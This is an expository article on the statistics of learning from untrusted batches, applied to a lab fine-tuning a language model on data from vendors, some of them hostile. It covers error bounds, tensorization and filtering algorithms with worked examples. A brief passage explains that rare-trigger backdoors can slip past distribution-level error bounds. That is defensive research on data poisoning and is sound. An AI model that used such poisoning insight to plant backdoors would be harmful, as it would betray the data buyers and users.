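# Learning from untrusted batches as a model of compromised data vendors and sources

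## What does it mean to learn from untrusted batches?

Learning from untrusted batches is a problem in statistical learning theory. A learner receives data from many parties and knows which party supplied each item. Most parties are honest, but the rest may have supplied anything. The learner has to estimate some feature of the honest data without knowing which parties are honest. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) posed the problem for discrete distributions, and other researchers have since extended it to averages, regression and classification.

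Companies that buy training data are in much the same position. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further on new examples. The examples come from several vendors, partners who license their text, and independent contributors. Suppose that a buyer has 20 suppliers, that each delivers 10,000 examples, and that two of them are hostile. The buyer's records show who delivered each example, but not which two suppliers to distrust. The paper assumes that a hostile source can corrupt every example it contributes, so these two suppliers could corrupt 20,000 examples. It notes that a defence built to survive some limited number of bad examples does not address this threat.

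The buyer could pool all 200,000 examples and train on them. The theory is about how much better a learner can do by keeping the deliveries separate.

### The model and its notation

A source is a party that supplies data, such as a user, a vendor, a labelling firm or a download site. A batch is everything that one source supplies. There are N sources with n samples each, and a fraction ε of the sources is corrupt, so the buyer above has N = 20, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. (Qiao and Valiant write m for the number of batches, k for their size and n for the number of possible values, which is worth knowing before opening the original.)

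In the basic problem, each sample takes one of s possible values, and the learner estimates the probability of each value. The error is the total variation distance between the estimated distribution p and the true distribution q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, summed over the s values.

For example, p and q might be two distributions over the words people meant when they typed "teh". Distribution p assigns probability 0.70 to "the", 0.20 to "ten" and 0.10 to "tea", while q assigns them 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The absolute differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.10. The event that the person meant "the" attains this distance, since its probability is 0.70 under p and 0.60 under q. The distance is hard to detect from a single sample, because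 an observer who sees one word and guesses whether it came from p or q can be right at most 55 percent of the time.

Honest sources may differ a little among themselves. The symbol η stands for the largest total variation distance between any honest source's distribution and the target distribution p. With that in place the model is a short procedure, which Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, set out in nearly these steps:

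1. At least (1 − ε)N honest sources each draw n independent samples from their own distribution, which lies within η of p.
2. An adversary with unlimited computing power reads all of the honest batches.
3. The adversary then writes the remaining batches, with any content whatever.
4. The learner receives all N batches in arbitrary order, with the boundaries between them intact, and outputs an estimate of p.

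Step 2 gives the adversary more information than a real vendor would usually have, since a vendor rarely gets to read its competitors' deliveries before making its own. This is deliberate, because a guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds against any less informed one. The corrupt batches need not look like independent draws from any distribution, and the vendors supplying them may coordinate. Because the order in step 4 is arbitrary, the learner has no reputations, prices or contract histories to use. A real buyer does have those, so in this respect the problem is easier for a real buyer than for the learner in the model.

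The order of samples within an honest batch carries no information, so Chen and colleagues replace each batch with a table of frequencies (the share of "the", the share of "ten", and so on). The learner's input is then N points, of which up to εN are arbitrary. ε must be below one half, because if ten suppliers draw faithfully from p and ten others draw faithfully from q, the learner cannot tell from the data which ten are honest.

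The fraction ε counts sources, regardless of how much data each one supplies. If one of 20 suppliers is hostile, ε is 0.05 even if that supplier delivers 40 percent of the data. Qiao and Valiant require only that honest batches contain at least n samples, so a learner can cut every batch down to n. This removes the large supplier's extra weight but discards data.

### The original setting was phone keyboards

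Qiao and Valiant's motivating example was millions of people texting, rather than data vendors. The learner wants the distribution of words that people intend by a given typo, or of words that tend to follow a given phrase. No single person types enough to estimate this distribution, so the learner has to combine data from many people. The parameter η allows for differences between them, since "some people have wider fingers than others". The corrupt fraction accounts for sabotage and publicity stunts. Their precedent was "Google bombing", in which groups of people used links to associate a website with a search phrase. In September 2006, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's biography as the top result. Qiao and Valiant expected similar groups to target auto-correct.

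So the original problem has very many sources with little data each, while the buyer has a handful of sources with a lot of data each. This matters because Qiao and Valiant's main theorem applies only when ε is below 1/900, so a buyer would need more than 900 suppliers before the theorem covered even one hostile supplier among them. They say that more careful constants would relax the limit slightly, but a slightly looser limit would not help a buyer with 20 suppliers.

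A later paper studies a setting that looks a good deal more like procurement. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) covers classifiers and other predictors learned from a constant and possibly small number of sources, whose batches grow. It allows any fraction of the sources below one half to be corrupt.

### Corrupt samples and corrupt sources

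Robust statistics is much older than the batch problem, and it mostly ignores where samples come from. Peter Huber proposed its best-known model in 1964. In that model, each sample is drawn from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary noise distribution with probability ε. Huber's adversary chooses the noise without seeing the honest samples, and can add bad points but not remove good ones (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

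Strong contamination drops both limits. The adversary inspects all the samples the honest process has produced, chooses up to a fraction ε of them, and replaces those with arbitrary points. An intermediate model lets the adversary shift the underlying distribution by up to ε in total variation distance, which amounts to adding and removing points without seeing the samples.

Under all of these models, some error remains no matter how much data the learner collects. In the typo example, if the truth is p, a heap of 200,000 samples contains about 140,000 cases of "the". A strong adversary with ε = 0.1 can change 20,000 samples, so it can turn 20,000 of those cases into "ten" and "tea" and make the heap look just like honest data from q. More data does not help the learner, because the number of samples the adversary can change grows in proportion.

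Keeping the batches separate makes p and q distinguishable. Under p, an honest supplier delivers about 7,000 cases of "the" in 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 46. Under q, it delivers about 6,000, so an honest batch from one distribution could not pass for an honest batch from the other. The two hostile suppliers cannot alter what the other 18 delivered, and to fake q the adversary would need to rewrite nearly every batch. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that as the batch size n grows, the distance between a whole batch from p and a whole batch from q rises at least in proportion to √n, until it nears its maximum of 1. The adversary can still cause error, but only by making its batches differ from the honest ones by amounts that are small on the scale of a batch's random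 variation.

When all batches have the same size, whole-source corruption is a restricted kind of strong contamination, because an adversary who controls εN sources controls a fraction ε of the samples. Any guarantee against strong contamination therefore also holds against whole-source corruption, and knowing which source each sample came from can only improve it. Guarantees against whole-source corruption do not, in general, hold against strong contamination. An adversary who can corrupt any 20,000 samples could corrupt 1,000 in each of the 20 deliveries. No batch would then be clean, so a theorem that requires most batches to be clean would not apply.

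*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (Ng, Berrett and Yu, 2026) uses a batch form of Huber's random version. Each source is corrupt with probability ε, independently of the others, and a corrupt source draws its entire batch from an arbitrary joint distribution. The number of corrupt sources is therefore random. With 20 vendors and ε = 0.1, two are corrupt on average, but five or more are corrupt about 4 percent of the time. This fluctuation matters with 20 vendors, though it hardly matters with millions of keyboards.

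### When does the adversary pick its sources?

Konstantinov and colleagues distinguish two adversaries. A fixed-set adversary controls a set of sources that does not depend on the data and that the learner does not know. It may read everyone's data before deciding what those sources will supply. A flexible-set adversary reads all N honest batches before choosing which εN of them to replace.

The fixed-set case corresponds to hackers who have broken into some of the parties and act together. It also covers a vendor who was hostile or compromised before delivering anything. Qiao and Valiant's model is of this type. The flexible-set case fits an intruder in the place where all deliveries end up, such as the buyer's own storage. Kamath and colleagues use this stronger form, in which the adversary sees a full set of clean batches and then corrupts a fraction of them.

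The flexible-set adversary is strictly stronger because it can bias the data by deletion alone. Given 20 honest deliveries with about 7,000 occurrences of "the" each, it could discard the two with the highest counts before writing any replacements. This would lower the average by only about eight occurrences in 7,000, but deletion does more damage when batches are small and vary widely.

An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, while an oblivious one must commit to its corruptions beforehand. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that seeing the sample gives an adversary no lasting advantage if the learner can gather polynomially more data and run its algorithm on a random subset. If all honest sources share one distribution, the theorem also applies to batches, with each batch treated as one data point. But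 if a method needs N sources to cope with an oblivious adversary, the number this approach requires for the same protection against an adaptive one grows as N⁴, with further factors on top. A method that needs 20 suppliers would then need more than 160,000, which might be feasible for a company that collects data from its keyboard users.

On some problems, the difference between the two kinds of adversary also can't be eliminated. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class of distributions, over infinitely many values, that a learner can learn when an oblivious adversary adds points but not when an adaptive one does. A buyer with few suppliers is therefore safer relying on theorems that already assume an adaptive adversary.

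### What the model takes for granted

Six assumptions matter most for anyone who wants to carry these theorems over to data suppliers.

- The learner knows which source supplied each sample. Narang and colleagues make this an explicit assumption and give contracted vendors and licensed providers as cases where it holds. It gets shakier when a supplier resells other people's data, or when one company trades under several names.
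- Honest sources are in the majority. Narang and colleagues use a different condition: more sources must teach the behaviour that the buyer wants than teach any single unwanted behaviour.
- Honest sources draw their data independently of one another, while corrupt ones may collude freely. Two vendors who hire the same annotators do not provide two independent batches, and one break-in at a shared contractor could corrupt several sources at once.
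- Honest sources resemble one another. Qiao and Valiant's guarantee includes an error term proportional to η, and Kamath and colleagues likewise claim tolerance only for mild differences. If a buyer orders medical text from one firm and computer code from another, the two distributions barely overlap, η is close to its maximum, and the guarantee is empty.
- Corruption is all or nothing. The adversary replaces a whole batch or leaves it alone. A labelling firm with one dishonest employee breaks this assumption, since only a fraction α of its samples is bad. Ng and colleagues credit Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2026) with a model that allows some corruption inside the otherwise honest batches.
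- Error is an average over the whole distribution. Total variation distance limits the absolute error on every event, and for a rare event such a limit means little. If a certain phrase turns up in one sample in 100,000, an estimate can be wrong about everything that follows the phrase and still lose no more than 0.00001 in distance. An attacker who plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, needs nothing more than that.

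## How accurately can a distribution be learned when some sources lie?

Qiao and Valiant settled this question up to constant factors. They measure error in ℓ1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Their algorithm has an error of O(η + ε/√n), meaning at most some fixed multiple of η + ε/√n, provided that there are enough sources and that very few of them are corrupt. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2n), even with unlimited sources and unlimited computing power. More exactly, no method can get below that figure with probability above one half in every case the model allows. (Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, write the same limit as η + ε/√(2n), because they measure η in ℓ1 distance too.)

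When each source provides n samples, keeping the batches separate instead of pooling them lowers the error floor by a factor of roughly √n. With 100 samples per source, the adversary can cause about a tenth as much error.

### Two coins that no learner can tell apart

The limit already appears when s = 2 and each sample is a coin flip. Suppose all honest sources flip the same coin, so η = 0, and 5 percent of the sources are corrupt. The learner wants to estimate the coin's probability of heads.

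When n = 1, each source reports a single flip. In world A, the coin lands heads with probability 10/19, about 0.526, and every corrupt source reports tails. Only the honest 95% of sources can report heads, so heads make up 0.95 × 10/19 of the reports, which is exactly half. In world B, the coin lands heads with probability 9/19 and every corrupt source reports heads, so again exactly half the reports are heads. Adding sources doesn't help the learner tell the worlds apart, because the reports split evenly in both. The two probabilities of heads differ by 1/19, or about 0.053, so any estimate is off by at least half that in one of the worlds.

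The same construction works for longer batches. Let P be the distribution of a whole honest batch in world A and Q the distribution of a whole honest batch in world B. With very many sources, all the learner can find out is the overall mixture of honest and corrupt batches. The adversary therefore looks for two distributions of corrupt batches, M_A and M_B, that make the mixtures equal:

(1 − ε)P + εM_A = (1 − ε)Q + εM_B

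In world A, the adversary supplies batches that are likelier under Q than under P, and in world B it does the reverse, until both mixtures give every batch (1 − ε) times the larger of its probabilities under P and Q. This takes a total weight of (1 − ε) times the total variation distance between P and Q. The adversary has weight ε, so it succeeds whenever the distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), and it can add any leftover weight to the same batches in both worlds. At greater distances it must fail, because a mixture that contains the honest part of both worlds would need more than ε of added weight. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves a general lower bound for Huber's model from pairs of indistinguishable worlds like these, and the batch problem is the case where each observation is a whole batch.

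With ε = 0.05 the threshold is 1/19, so the adversary can hide a gap of 0.053 between two coins when each batch is a single flip. For batches of n = 100 flips, the two batch distributions must be within 0.053 of each other. Near one half, the distance between these distributions is about 7.96 times the gap between the coins, so the adversary can hide a gap of only 0.053/7.96, or about 0.0066. The table repeats the calculation for other batch sizes. Both columns are lower limits on the ℓ1 error, because the ℓ1 distance between two coins is twice the gap and the learner can do no better than guess the midpoint.

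| Samples per source (n) | Gap that 5 percent corrupt sources can hide | Qiao and Valiant's ε/√(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0066 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00066 | 0.00035 |

Qiao and Valiant's figures are lower because they bound the distance between batches with a general inequality (Pinsker's) instead of calculating it for coins. This bound is enough for their theorem, which needs only the right dependence on n.

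When n = 100, the corrupt batches look quite ordinary. In world A, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5033, and the corrupt batches contain 44 heads on average and never more than 49. An honest batch has 44 heads or fewer about one time in eight, so the learner can't identify a single corrupt batch from its count. If the adversary put only 20 heads in each of its batches, the overall average would fall further, but the learner could discard those batches, which make up 5 percent of the total, because honest sources almost never produce that count. Jain and Orlitsky explain the ε/√n limit by noting that a standard deviation is of order 1/√n, so corrupt batches that stay within a few standard deviations of the honest ones can move the overall average by only about ε/√n.

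### Why longer batches help and more sources do not

Having more samples in each batch makes small differences easier to detect. If two coins differ by a gap g, their expected numbers of heads in n flips differ by ng, while the standard deviation of the count is about √n/2. The expected counts are therefore about 2g√n standard deviations apart. For the coins with a gap of 0.0066, that is 0.013 standard deviations for one flip and 0.13 for a hundred.

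Qiao and Valiant call the general version of this fact tensorization, because the distribution of n independent samples can be written as an array of products (a tensor). They prove that if two distributions are at total variation distance g, and g is below 1/(15√n), then batches of n samples from them are at distance at least g√n/15. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, improved the constant from 1/15 to about 0.18 and dropped the condition on g, so that the batch distance is at least 0.18 times the smaller of 1 and g√n. He also showed that the batch distance is at most g√n for two coins placed symmetrically around one half. For n = 100, the amplification must therefore lie between 1.8 and 10, as the value of 7.96 used above does.

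Tensorization limits the adversary because corrupting a fraction ε of the batches changes the mixture of batches by at most ε. If two distributions can still be confused after such a change, their batch distributions must be within about ε of each other, so the original distributions can differ by only about ε/√n in a single sample, where n is the number of samples per batch.

Adding sources reduces the ordinary sampling error, which is of order √(s/(nN)) when every source is honest, but it does not reduce the ε/√n term if the fraction ε of hostile sources stays the same. If a buyer goes from 20 suppliers to 40 and the number of hostile suppliers rises from two to four, the term is unchanged. If the number of hostile suppliers stays at two, ε halves and so does the term. Quadrupling the size of every delivery would also halve it.

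The √n rate is the slowest amplification possible. It occurs for coins with biases near one half, and rare events are amplified faster. Kontorovich compares a coin that lands heads with probability 1/n to one that never does. Batches of n flips from these coins are easy to tell apart, at a distance above 0.63, whereas batches from two coins near one half with the same gap of 1/n are within 1/√n of each other. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases. Up to constant factors, the distance between batches of n flips from coins with biases a and b is the smallest of 1, n|a − b|, and √n|a − b| / √((a + b)(2 − a − b)). The last is smallest near one half, which gives the √n rate, and n|a − b| is smallest for very rare events.

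With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the largest probability that the adversary can make indistinguishable from zero is about 0.00054. This is only a twelfth of the gap it can hide near one half, but it is the event's whole probability. The adversary can therefore make a phrase that honest people use about five times in 10,000 look like an invention of the corrupt sources.

### What honest differences cost

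The 2η in the lower bound requires no adversary. Suppose that η = 0.01 and every honest source flips a fair coin. The target's probability of heads could be either 0.51 or 0.49, because the fair coin is within 0.01 of both. All the honest sources may differ from the target in the same direction, and the learner cannot detect this with any amount of data. The learner's best answer is 0.50, which has an ℓ1 error of 0.02 in either case.

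When deliveries are long, even a small η makes 2η the larger term. For the buyer with ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the adversary's term, ε/√(2n), is about 0.0007, so 2η exceeds it once η passes 0.00035. Few pairs of vendors would match that closely, even if they followed the same instructions. The buyer's worst-case limit therefore depends almost entirely on how much honest suppliers differ, and very little on the two hostile ones.

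### The subset algorithm

To show that error of order η + ε/√n is achievable, Qiao and Valiant had to find a method that works for any number of values s. Jain and Orlitsky point out that when s is large, even honest batches seem wrong as a whole, so looking for batches that seem wrong in this way does not work. For example, if 10,000 words are equally likely and a batch contains 100 samples, at least 9,900 of the words are missing from it, and its ℓ1 distance from the truth is at least 1.98 out of a possible 2. But for any one fixed set of words, the share of an honest batch that falls in the set is usually within a few multiples of 1/√n of the set's true probability.

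Qiao and Valiant therefore work with sets of values. For a set S, let p(S) be its total probability under the target distribution. Every sample is either in S or outside it, so estimating p(S) is again a coin-flipping problem.

1. In each batch, count how many of the n samples fall in S.
2. Work out what share of the batches has a count of 0, what share has a count of 1, and so on up to n.
3. Slide a window of width 4η along the possible values of p(S). At each position, use linear programming (a standard, fast method of optimization) to check whether some mixture of coins with biases inside the window would produce shares within 2ε of the observed ones, in total variation distance.
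4. Take the midpoint of the first window that passes as the estimate of p(S).
5. Repeat this for every subset S of the s values. Then find, by linear programming again, a distribution whose probability for every subset agrees with the estimate to within 3η + 60ε/√n.

A window centred near the truth passes step 3. Honest batches come from coins whose biases are within η of p(S), and with enough batches the observed shares are within 1.5ε of what those coins would produce. Tensorization rules out windows that are far from the truth. If such a window passed, the mixture of coins inside it would be within 4ε of the honest mixture. But two mixtures whose biases are separated by a gap g are at least g√n/15 apart, so g can be at most 60ε/√n.

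The condition that ε be below 1/900 also comes from this step. The inequality applies only to gaps below 1/(15√n), and 60ε/√n is that small only when ε is below 1/900. The condition reflects the method of proof, and Jain and Orlitsky later proved guarantees for ε up to 0.4. The lower bound holds for every ε below one half.

If the estimates are accurate, step 5 has a solution, because the target p satisfies every constraint. Any other solution assigns every subset a probability within 6η + 120ε/√n of the one p assigns, so the same bound holds for its total variation distance from p.

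If a learner simply pools the data, the adversary can add at most ε to its error in total variation distance. When the honest sources are identical, the proven bound of 120ε/√n is better than that only if √n exceeds 120, which means more than 14,400 samples per source. The buyer with 10,000 samples from each supplier would get a weaker guarantee from this theorem than from pooling, even if ε were small enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem establishes how the achievable error scales with n, but the constant of 120 makes it a poor guide to the size of the error for any particular n.

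Estimating the probability of each value separately would take far less computation than going through all the subsets, but the errors could add up. With 1,000 values, an adversary might push 500 of the estimates up and 500 down by a small amount e each, for a total variation error of 500e. The subset algorithm prevents this because it also estimates the probability of those 500 values taken together.

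The drawback is that s values have 2^s subsets. Each subset takes little time, and the three possible meanings of "teh" have only eight. But 20 values have about a million subsets, and 100 values have about 10^30, too many for any computer to check. Qiao and Valiant suggested that a modest random selection of subsets might be enough. A number proportional to s would suffice if the errors in the estimates were independent, but the learner would need exponentially many if an adversary could choose every error freely. The real adversary's control over the errors is between these two extremes, and Qiao and Valiant left open whether a modest selection is enough in that case.

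The algorithm needs on the order of (s + n + log(1/δ))/ε² sources, where δ is the probability that it fails. The n appears because step 2 has to estimate n + 1 shares to an accuracy of about ε. The s appears because the estimates have to be right for all 2^s subsets at once, and the logarithm of 2^s is proportional to s. Qiao and Valiant do not specify the constant factor. If it were 1, then with 100 possible words, 50 samples per person and ε = 0.001, the algorithm would need about 150 million people. A keyboard maker might have that many users, but a buyer of datasets would not have that many sources.

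This requirement rises with n, which is odd because longer batches carry more information. Jain and Orlitsky consider this a defect of the algorithm. When s is much smaller than n, the guaranteed error is larger than the ordinary sampling error √(s/(nN)), so the learner needs more sources than necessary.

### The tensor algorithm

Qiao and Valiant's other algorithm avoids the exponential dependence on s. It treats each batch as a sequence of n samples and records the fraction of batches equal to each possible sequence in an array with s^n entries. If all sources were honest and there were enough of them, each entry would be close to a product of probabilities, such as p(the) × p(ten) × p(the) for "the, ten, the". An array of such products has rank 1. Corrupt batches change the array by at most ε in total variation distance, so the learner can look for a distribution q whose array of products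 is close to the observed one. Tensorization then implies that q is close to p.

Finding the best rank-1 approximation of an arbitrary array is NP-hard once n is 3 or more. Qiao and Valiant get around this by building a list of candidates. One candidate is the distribution of the first sample across all batches. The algorithm then groups the batches by their first sample, removes that sample, and repeats the procedure within each group.

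The grouping works because the corrupt batches cannot make every candidate inaccurate. If the first samples of corrupt batches are distributed much like those of honest batches, the candidate taken from all the batches is accurate. Otherwise, corrupt batches must start with some value, say "the", less often than honest ones do. The group of batches that start with "the" then contains a smaller fraction of corrupt batches than the whole collection, and the algorithm continues with this group. Qiao and Valiant prove that with enough batches, at least one candidate on the list is within about 6ε/n of p in total variation distance.

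For batches of more than about 300 samples, 6ε/n is smaller than the lowest error that any method can guarantee for a single answer. This is possible because the 6ε/n bound applies to a list of candidates. In the coin example, the list would contain a good estimate for world A and another for world B, with no way to tell from the data which is right. The algorithm picks the candidate whose array of products best matches the observed array, and that choice has an error of at most 165ε/√n.

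Qiao and Valiant state this theorem for ε below 1/900, the same condition as in their other theorem, but the last step of the proof as written requires ε below 1/2,475. Replacing their inequality with Kontorovich's would repair the step, allow ε up to about 1/61, and reduce the constant from 165 to about 61.

The amount of data required is a more serious obstacle, because the learner has to estimate the frequency of every possible sequence. It needs (sn)^O(n)/ε² batches, apart from a factor for the failure probability. With three words, there are 59,049 possible sequences for a batch of 10 samples and about 3.5 billion for a batch of 20. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, object that in most applications nobody could collect enough data to see essentially every possible batch. The algorithm is therefore usable only for very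 short batches, where keeping them separate helps least.

It also requires η = 0, meaning that every honest source draws from exactly the same distribution. If honest sources differ, the observed array is an average of different arrays of products, and such an average generally does not have rank 1. Grouping by the first sample adds another problem, because batches that start with "the" come disproportionately from honest people who use "the" more often. The subset algorithm tolerates such differences but is too slow for a large vocabulary. Both groups that published faster methods in 2019 allowed for differences between honest sources and aimed for an error within a factor of about √log(1/ε) of the optimum, a target that Kamath and colleagues still use.

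## Can the best accuracy be reached by a practical algorithm?

A practical algorithm can come within a small factor of the best accuracy. The filter that Jain and Orlitsky published in 2019 runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its error is O(η + ε√(log(1/ε)/n)). Compared with the ε/√n limit, the extra factor of √log(1/ε) is about 1.5 when ε = 0.1 and 2.6 when ε = 0.001.

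The filter deletes suspicious batches and averages the rest. To identify the suspicious batches, it has to find a set of values on which the corrupt batches stand out, without searching all 2^s sets.

### Two estimates of the same variance

If every batch is an honest sample of size n from p, the number of samples in a batch that fall in any given set S follows a binomial distribution, so the share in S has variance p(S)(1 − p(S))/n. The filter uses the average share across batches to estimate this variance, then compares the estimate with the observed variance of the shares.

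Suppose the corrupt batches all have shares that differ from p(S) by Δ in the same direction. They move the average by about εΔ and add about εΔ² to the observed variance, but change the predicted variance by at most εΔ/n. If the excess variance is at most about ε log(1/ε)/n, then Δ is at most about √(log(1/ε)/n), and the average is wrong by at most about ε√(log(1/ε)/n). The filter cannot enforce a much smaller Δ, because the most extreme fraction ε of honest batches already lie about √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the average.

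Looking for the set with the largest variance would not work. A set with probability one half varies more than a rare word does, even when nobody cheats, so the filter has to subtract the prediction first. It works as follows:

1. Find a set S whose shares vary much more than their average predicts. If no set exceeds a chosen limit, stop and return the average of the remaining batches.
2. Take the median share of S over all the original batches as a rough estimate of p(S).
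3. Give each batch a corruption score for S. The score is zero if the batch's share is within a chosen distance of the median, and otherwise it is the squared distance.
4. Delete a batch at random, with probability proportional to its score. Repeat until the total score falls below a second limit.
5. Go back to step 1.

Honest batches sometimes have positive scores too. Jain and Orlitsky prove that, with enough batches, the total score of the honest ones is below a known bound for every set S. Step 4 continues only while the total score of all remaining batches is at least 20 times that bound, so each deletion removes an honest batch with probability at most 1/20. With high probability, the whole run removes at most a fraction ε/6 of the honest batches.

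### One pass on ten batches

Suppose ten people each complete the phrase "see you" 100 times with "soon", "later", "there" or "then". Each word has a true probability of 0.25. Batches 9 and 10 are corrupt, so ε = 0.2.

| Batch | soon | later | there | then | soon or later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 49 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 27 | 31 | 23 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 23 | 57 | 0 |
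| 4 | 24 | 17 | 28 | 31 | 41 | 110 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 20 | 23 | 57 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 29 | 26 | 27 | 47 | 0 |
| 7 | 29 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 52 | 0 |
| 8 | 25 | 26 | 22 | 27 | 51 | 0 |
| 9 | 34 | 33 | 16 | 17 | 67 | 240 |
| 10 | 32 | 35 | 17 | 16 | 67 | 240 |

Neither corrupt batch looks very odd on any single word. Batch 10 contains "soon" 32 times, and batch 3, which is honest, contains it 31 times. The next table compares the observed and predicted variances of the counts. It lists only seven sets because a set and its complement always have the same variance.

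| Set | Observed variance | Predicted variance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| soon | 25.8 | 19.5 | 6.3 |
| later | 29.6 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| there | 23.8 | 17.9 | 5.9 |
| then | 21.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| soon, later | 67.2 | 24.9 | 42.4 |
| soon, there | 14.9 | 25.0 | −10.1 |
| soon, then | 18.3 | 25.0 | −6.7 |

The set {soon, later} stands out because both words have high counts in the two corrupt batches, which adds to the variance of their combined count. In honest batches, a high count of one word tends to go with lower counts of the others.

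The median count for this set is 51.5. In Jain and Orlitsky's proof, a batch gets a positive score only if its share is more than 3√(ln(6e/ε)/n) from the median. Here that distance is 63 percentage points, so no batch could qualify. The example instead uses a distance of 10 points and stops deleting when the total score is below 200. Both values were chosen for illustration.

The total score is 591. The first deletion has a 41 percent chance of removing batch 9, a 41 percent chance of removing batch 10, and a 19 percent chance of removing batch 4. Deletions continue until both corrupt batches are gone, and in about 44 percent of runs they also remove batch 4.

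Pooling all ten batches gives {soon, later} a probability of 0.534, an error of 0.034. Removing batches 9 and 10 reduces the error to zero, but only because the honest counts in this example average exactly 25. Removing batch 4 as well raises the error to 0.013. If batch 4 is kept, no set exceeds its predicted variance by more than 1.8 on the second pass, and the filter stops.

### Finding the revealing set

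To avoid checking every set, Jain and Orlitsky express the problem using an s × s matrix D. D is the observed covariance of the batches' word frequencies minus the covariance that their average predicts. The excess variance of S is the sum of the entries of D whose row and column both belong to S.

The task is then to give each value a plus or minus sign, depending on whether it belongs to S, so that a quadratic expression is as large as possible. This is NP-hard in general, but Noga Alon and Assaf Naor had already found a good approximation for a closely related quantity, the cut norm of a matrix. The cut norm is the largest absolute sum of entries obtainable by choosing some rows and some columns. Their method replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with the inner product of the two vectors. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve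 efficiently. A randomized rounding step then turns the vectors back into signs.

The set found this way has an absolute excess at least 0.56 times the largest of any set. In the example, that means at least 23.7, which only {soon, later} reaches. This approximation is enough for the filter, because if the excess it finds is small, the excess of every other set must be small too.

In 2020, Chen and colleagues showed that the rounding step is unnecessary. Their version scores batches directly from the relaxed solution and reduces their weights instead of deleting batches at random. A batch with the highest score loses all its weight, and one with half that score loses half. If the method used {soon, later} in the example, with distances measured from the overall average, the corrupt batches would lose all of their combined weight of 2, and the eight honest batches would lose 1.6 of their 8.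 The method relies on the corrupt batches losing more weight than the honest ones at each step.

### How practical is the filter?

Jain and Orlitsky's guarantee requires on the order of s/(ε² log(1/ε)) sources. If the constant factor were 1, a corrupt fraction of ε = 0.1 would require about 43 sources per possible value. With fewer sources, but still many more than s, the error is of the same order as ordinary sampling error, √(s/(nN)).

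The proven bound on the filter's ℓ1 error is 100ε√(ln(6e/ε)/n). For the buyer with ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.23, whereas pooling adds at most 0.20. The filter's guarantee is better than pooling's only above about 12,700 samples per source. That is only slightly below the 14,400 needed for Qiao and Valiant's subset algorithm, though the filter's bound applies to much larger values of ε.

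In simulations, the filter's error was far below its proven bound. Jain and Orlitsky compared the filter with pooling and with an "oracle" that is given the list of corrupt batches and ignores them. They averaged ten trials for each setting and varied the number of values, the batch size, the corrupt fraction and the number of batches. The filter ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.4, its error nearly matched the oracle's and was orders of magnitude below that of pooling. The proven bound for those settings is 2.4, which guarantees nothing because the ℓ1 distance cannot exceed 2.

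The simulations also showed that a corrupt distribution does the most damage at an intermediate distance from the truth, because a distant one is easy to filter out and a very close one does little harm. Jain and Orlitsky therefore tried several distances and reported the worst result for each setting. The filter still gave accurate estimates at ε = 0.49. As they added batches, the oracle's error kept falling while the filter's levelled off, as the lower bound requires.

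All of these data were synthetic, the honest batches followed the model exactly, and one experiment had 80,000 of them. Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments also used synthetic data. Jain and Orlitsky set the filter's limits with a small simulation instead of the constants in the proof. Their results are good evidence that the filter is fast and that its proven constants are too pessimistic, but don't show how it performs on data from real suppliers.

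Real suppliers would also differ from one another, which adds variance that the binomial formula doesn't include. With 10,000 samples per source, the formula gives a variance of at most 0.000025 for a share. If half the honest suppliers were one percentage point above the target on some set and half were one point below, their differences alone would add 0.0001. The filter's limits can be raised to allow for this, but that adds an error of order η.

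### What a sum-of-squares proof contributes

Chen and colleagues reached the same error in 2019 with a different and much slower method. They look for a group of (1 − ε)N batches that deviate from the group's average no more than honest batches would. For every set of values, they limit the average t-th power of the deviation, where t is even.

Higher moments give outliers more weight. Kamath and colleagues point out that limiting the variance alone (t = 2) leaves an error of order √(ε/n). When ε = 0.01, √(ε/n) is ten times ε/√n. For a fixed t of at least 4, Chen and colleagues prove an error of O(η + ε^(1−1/t)√(t/n)). When t is about log(1/ε), the extra factor of ε^(−1/t) is a constant, and the error becomes O(η + ε√(log(1/ε)/n)).

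Finding such a group directly means solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is NP-hard in general. Sum-of-squares proofs offer a way to avoid this difficulty. Such a proof shows that a quantity is not negative by using the given equations to rewrite it in terms of squares. For example, if x² = 1, then 1 − x equals ½(x − 1)². A square cannot be negative, so x is at most 1.

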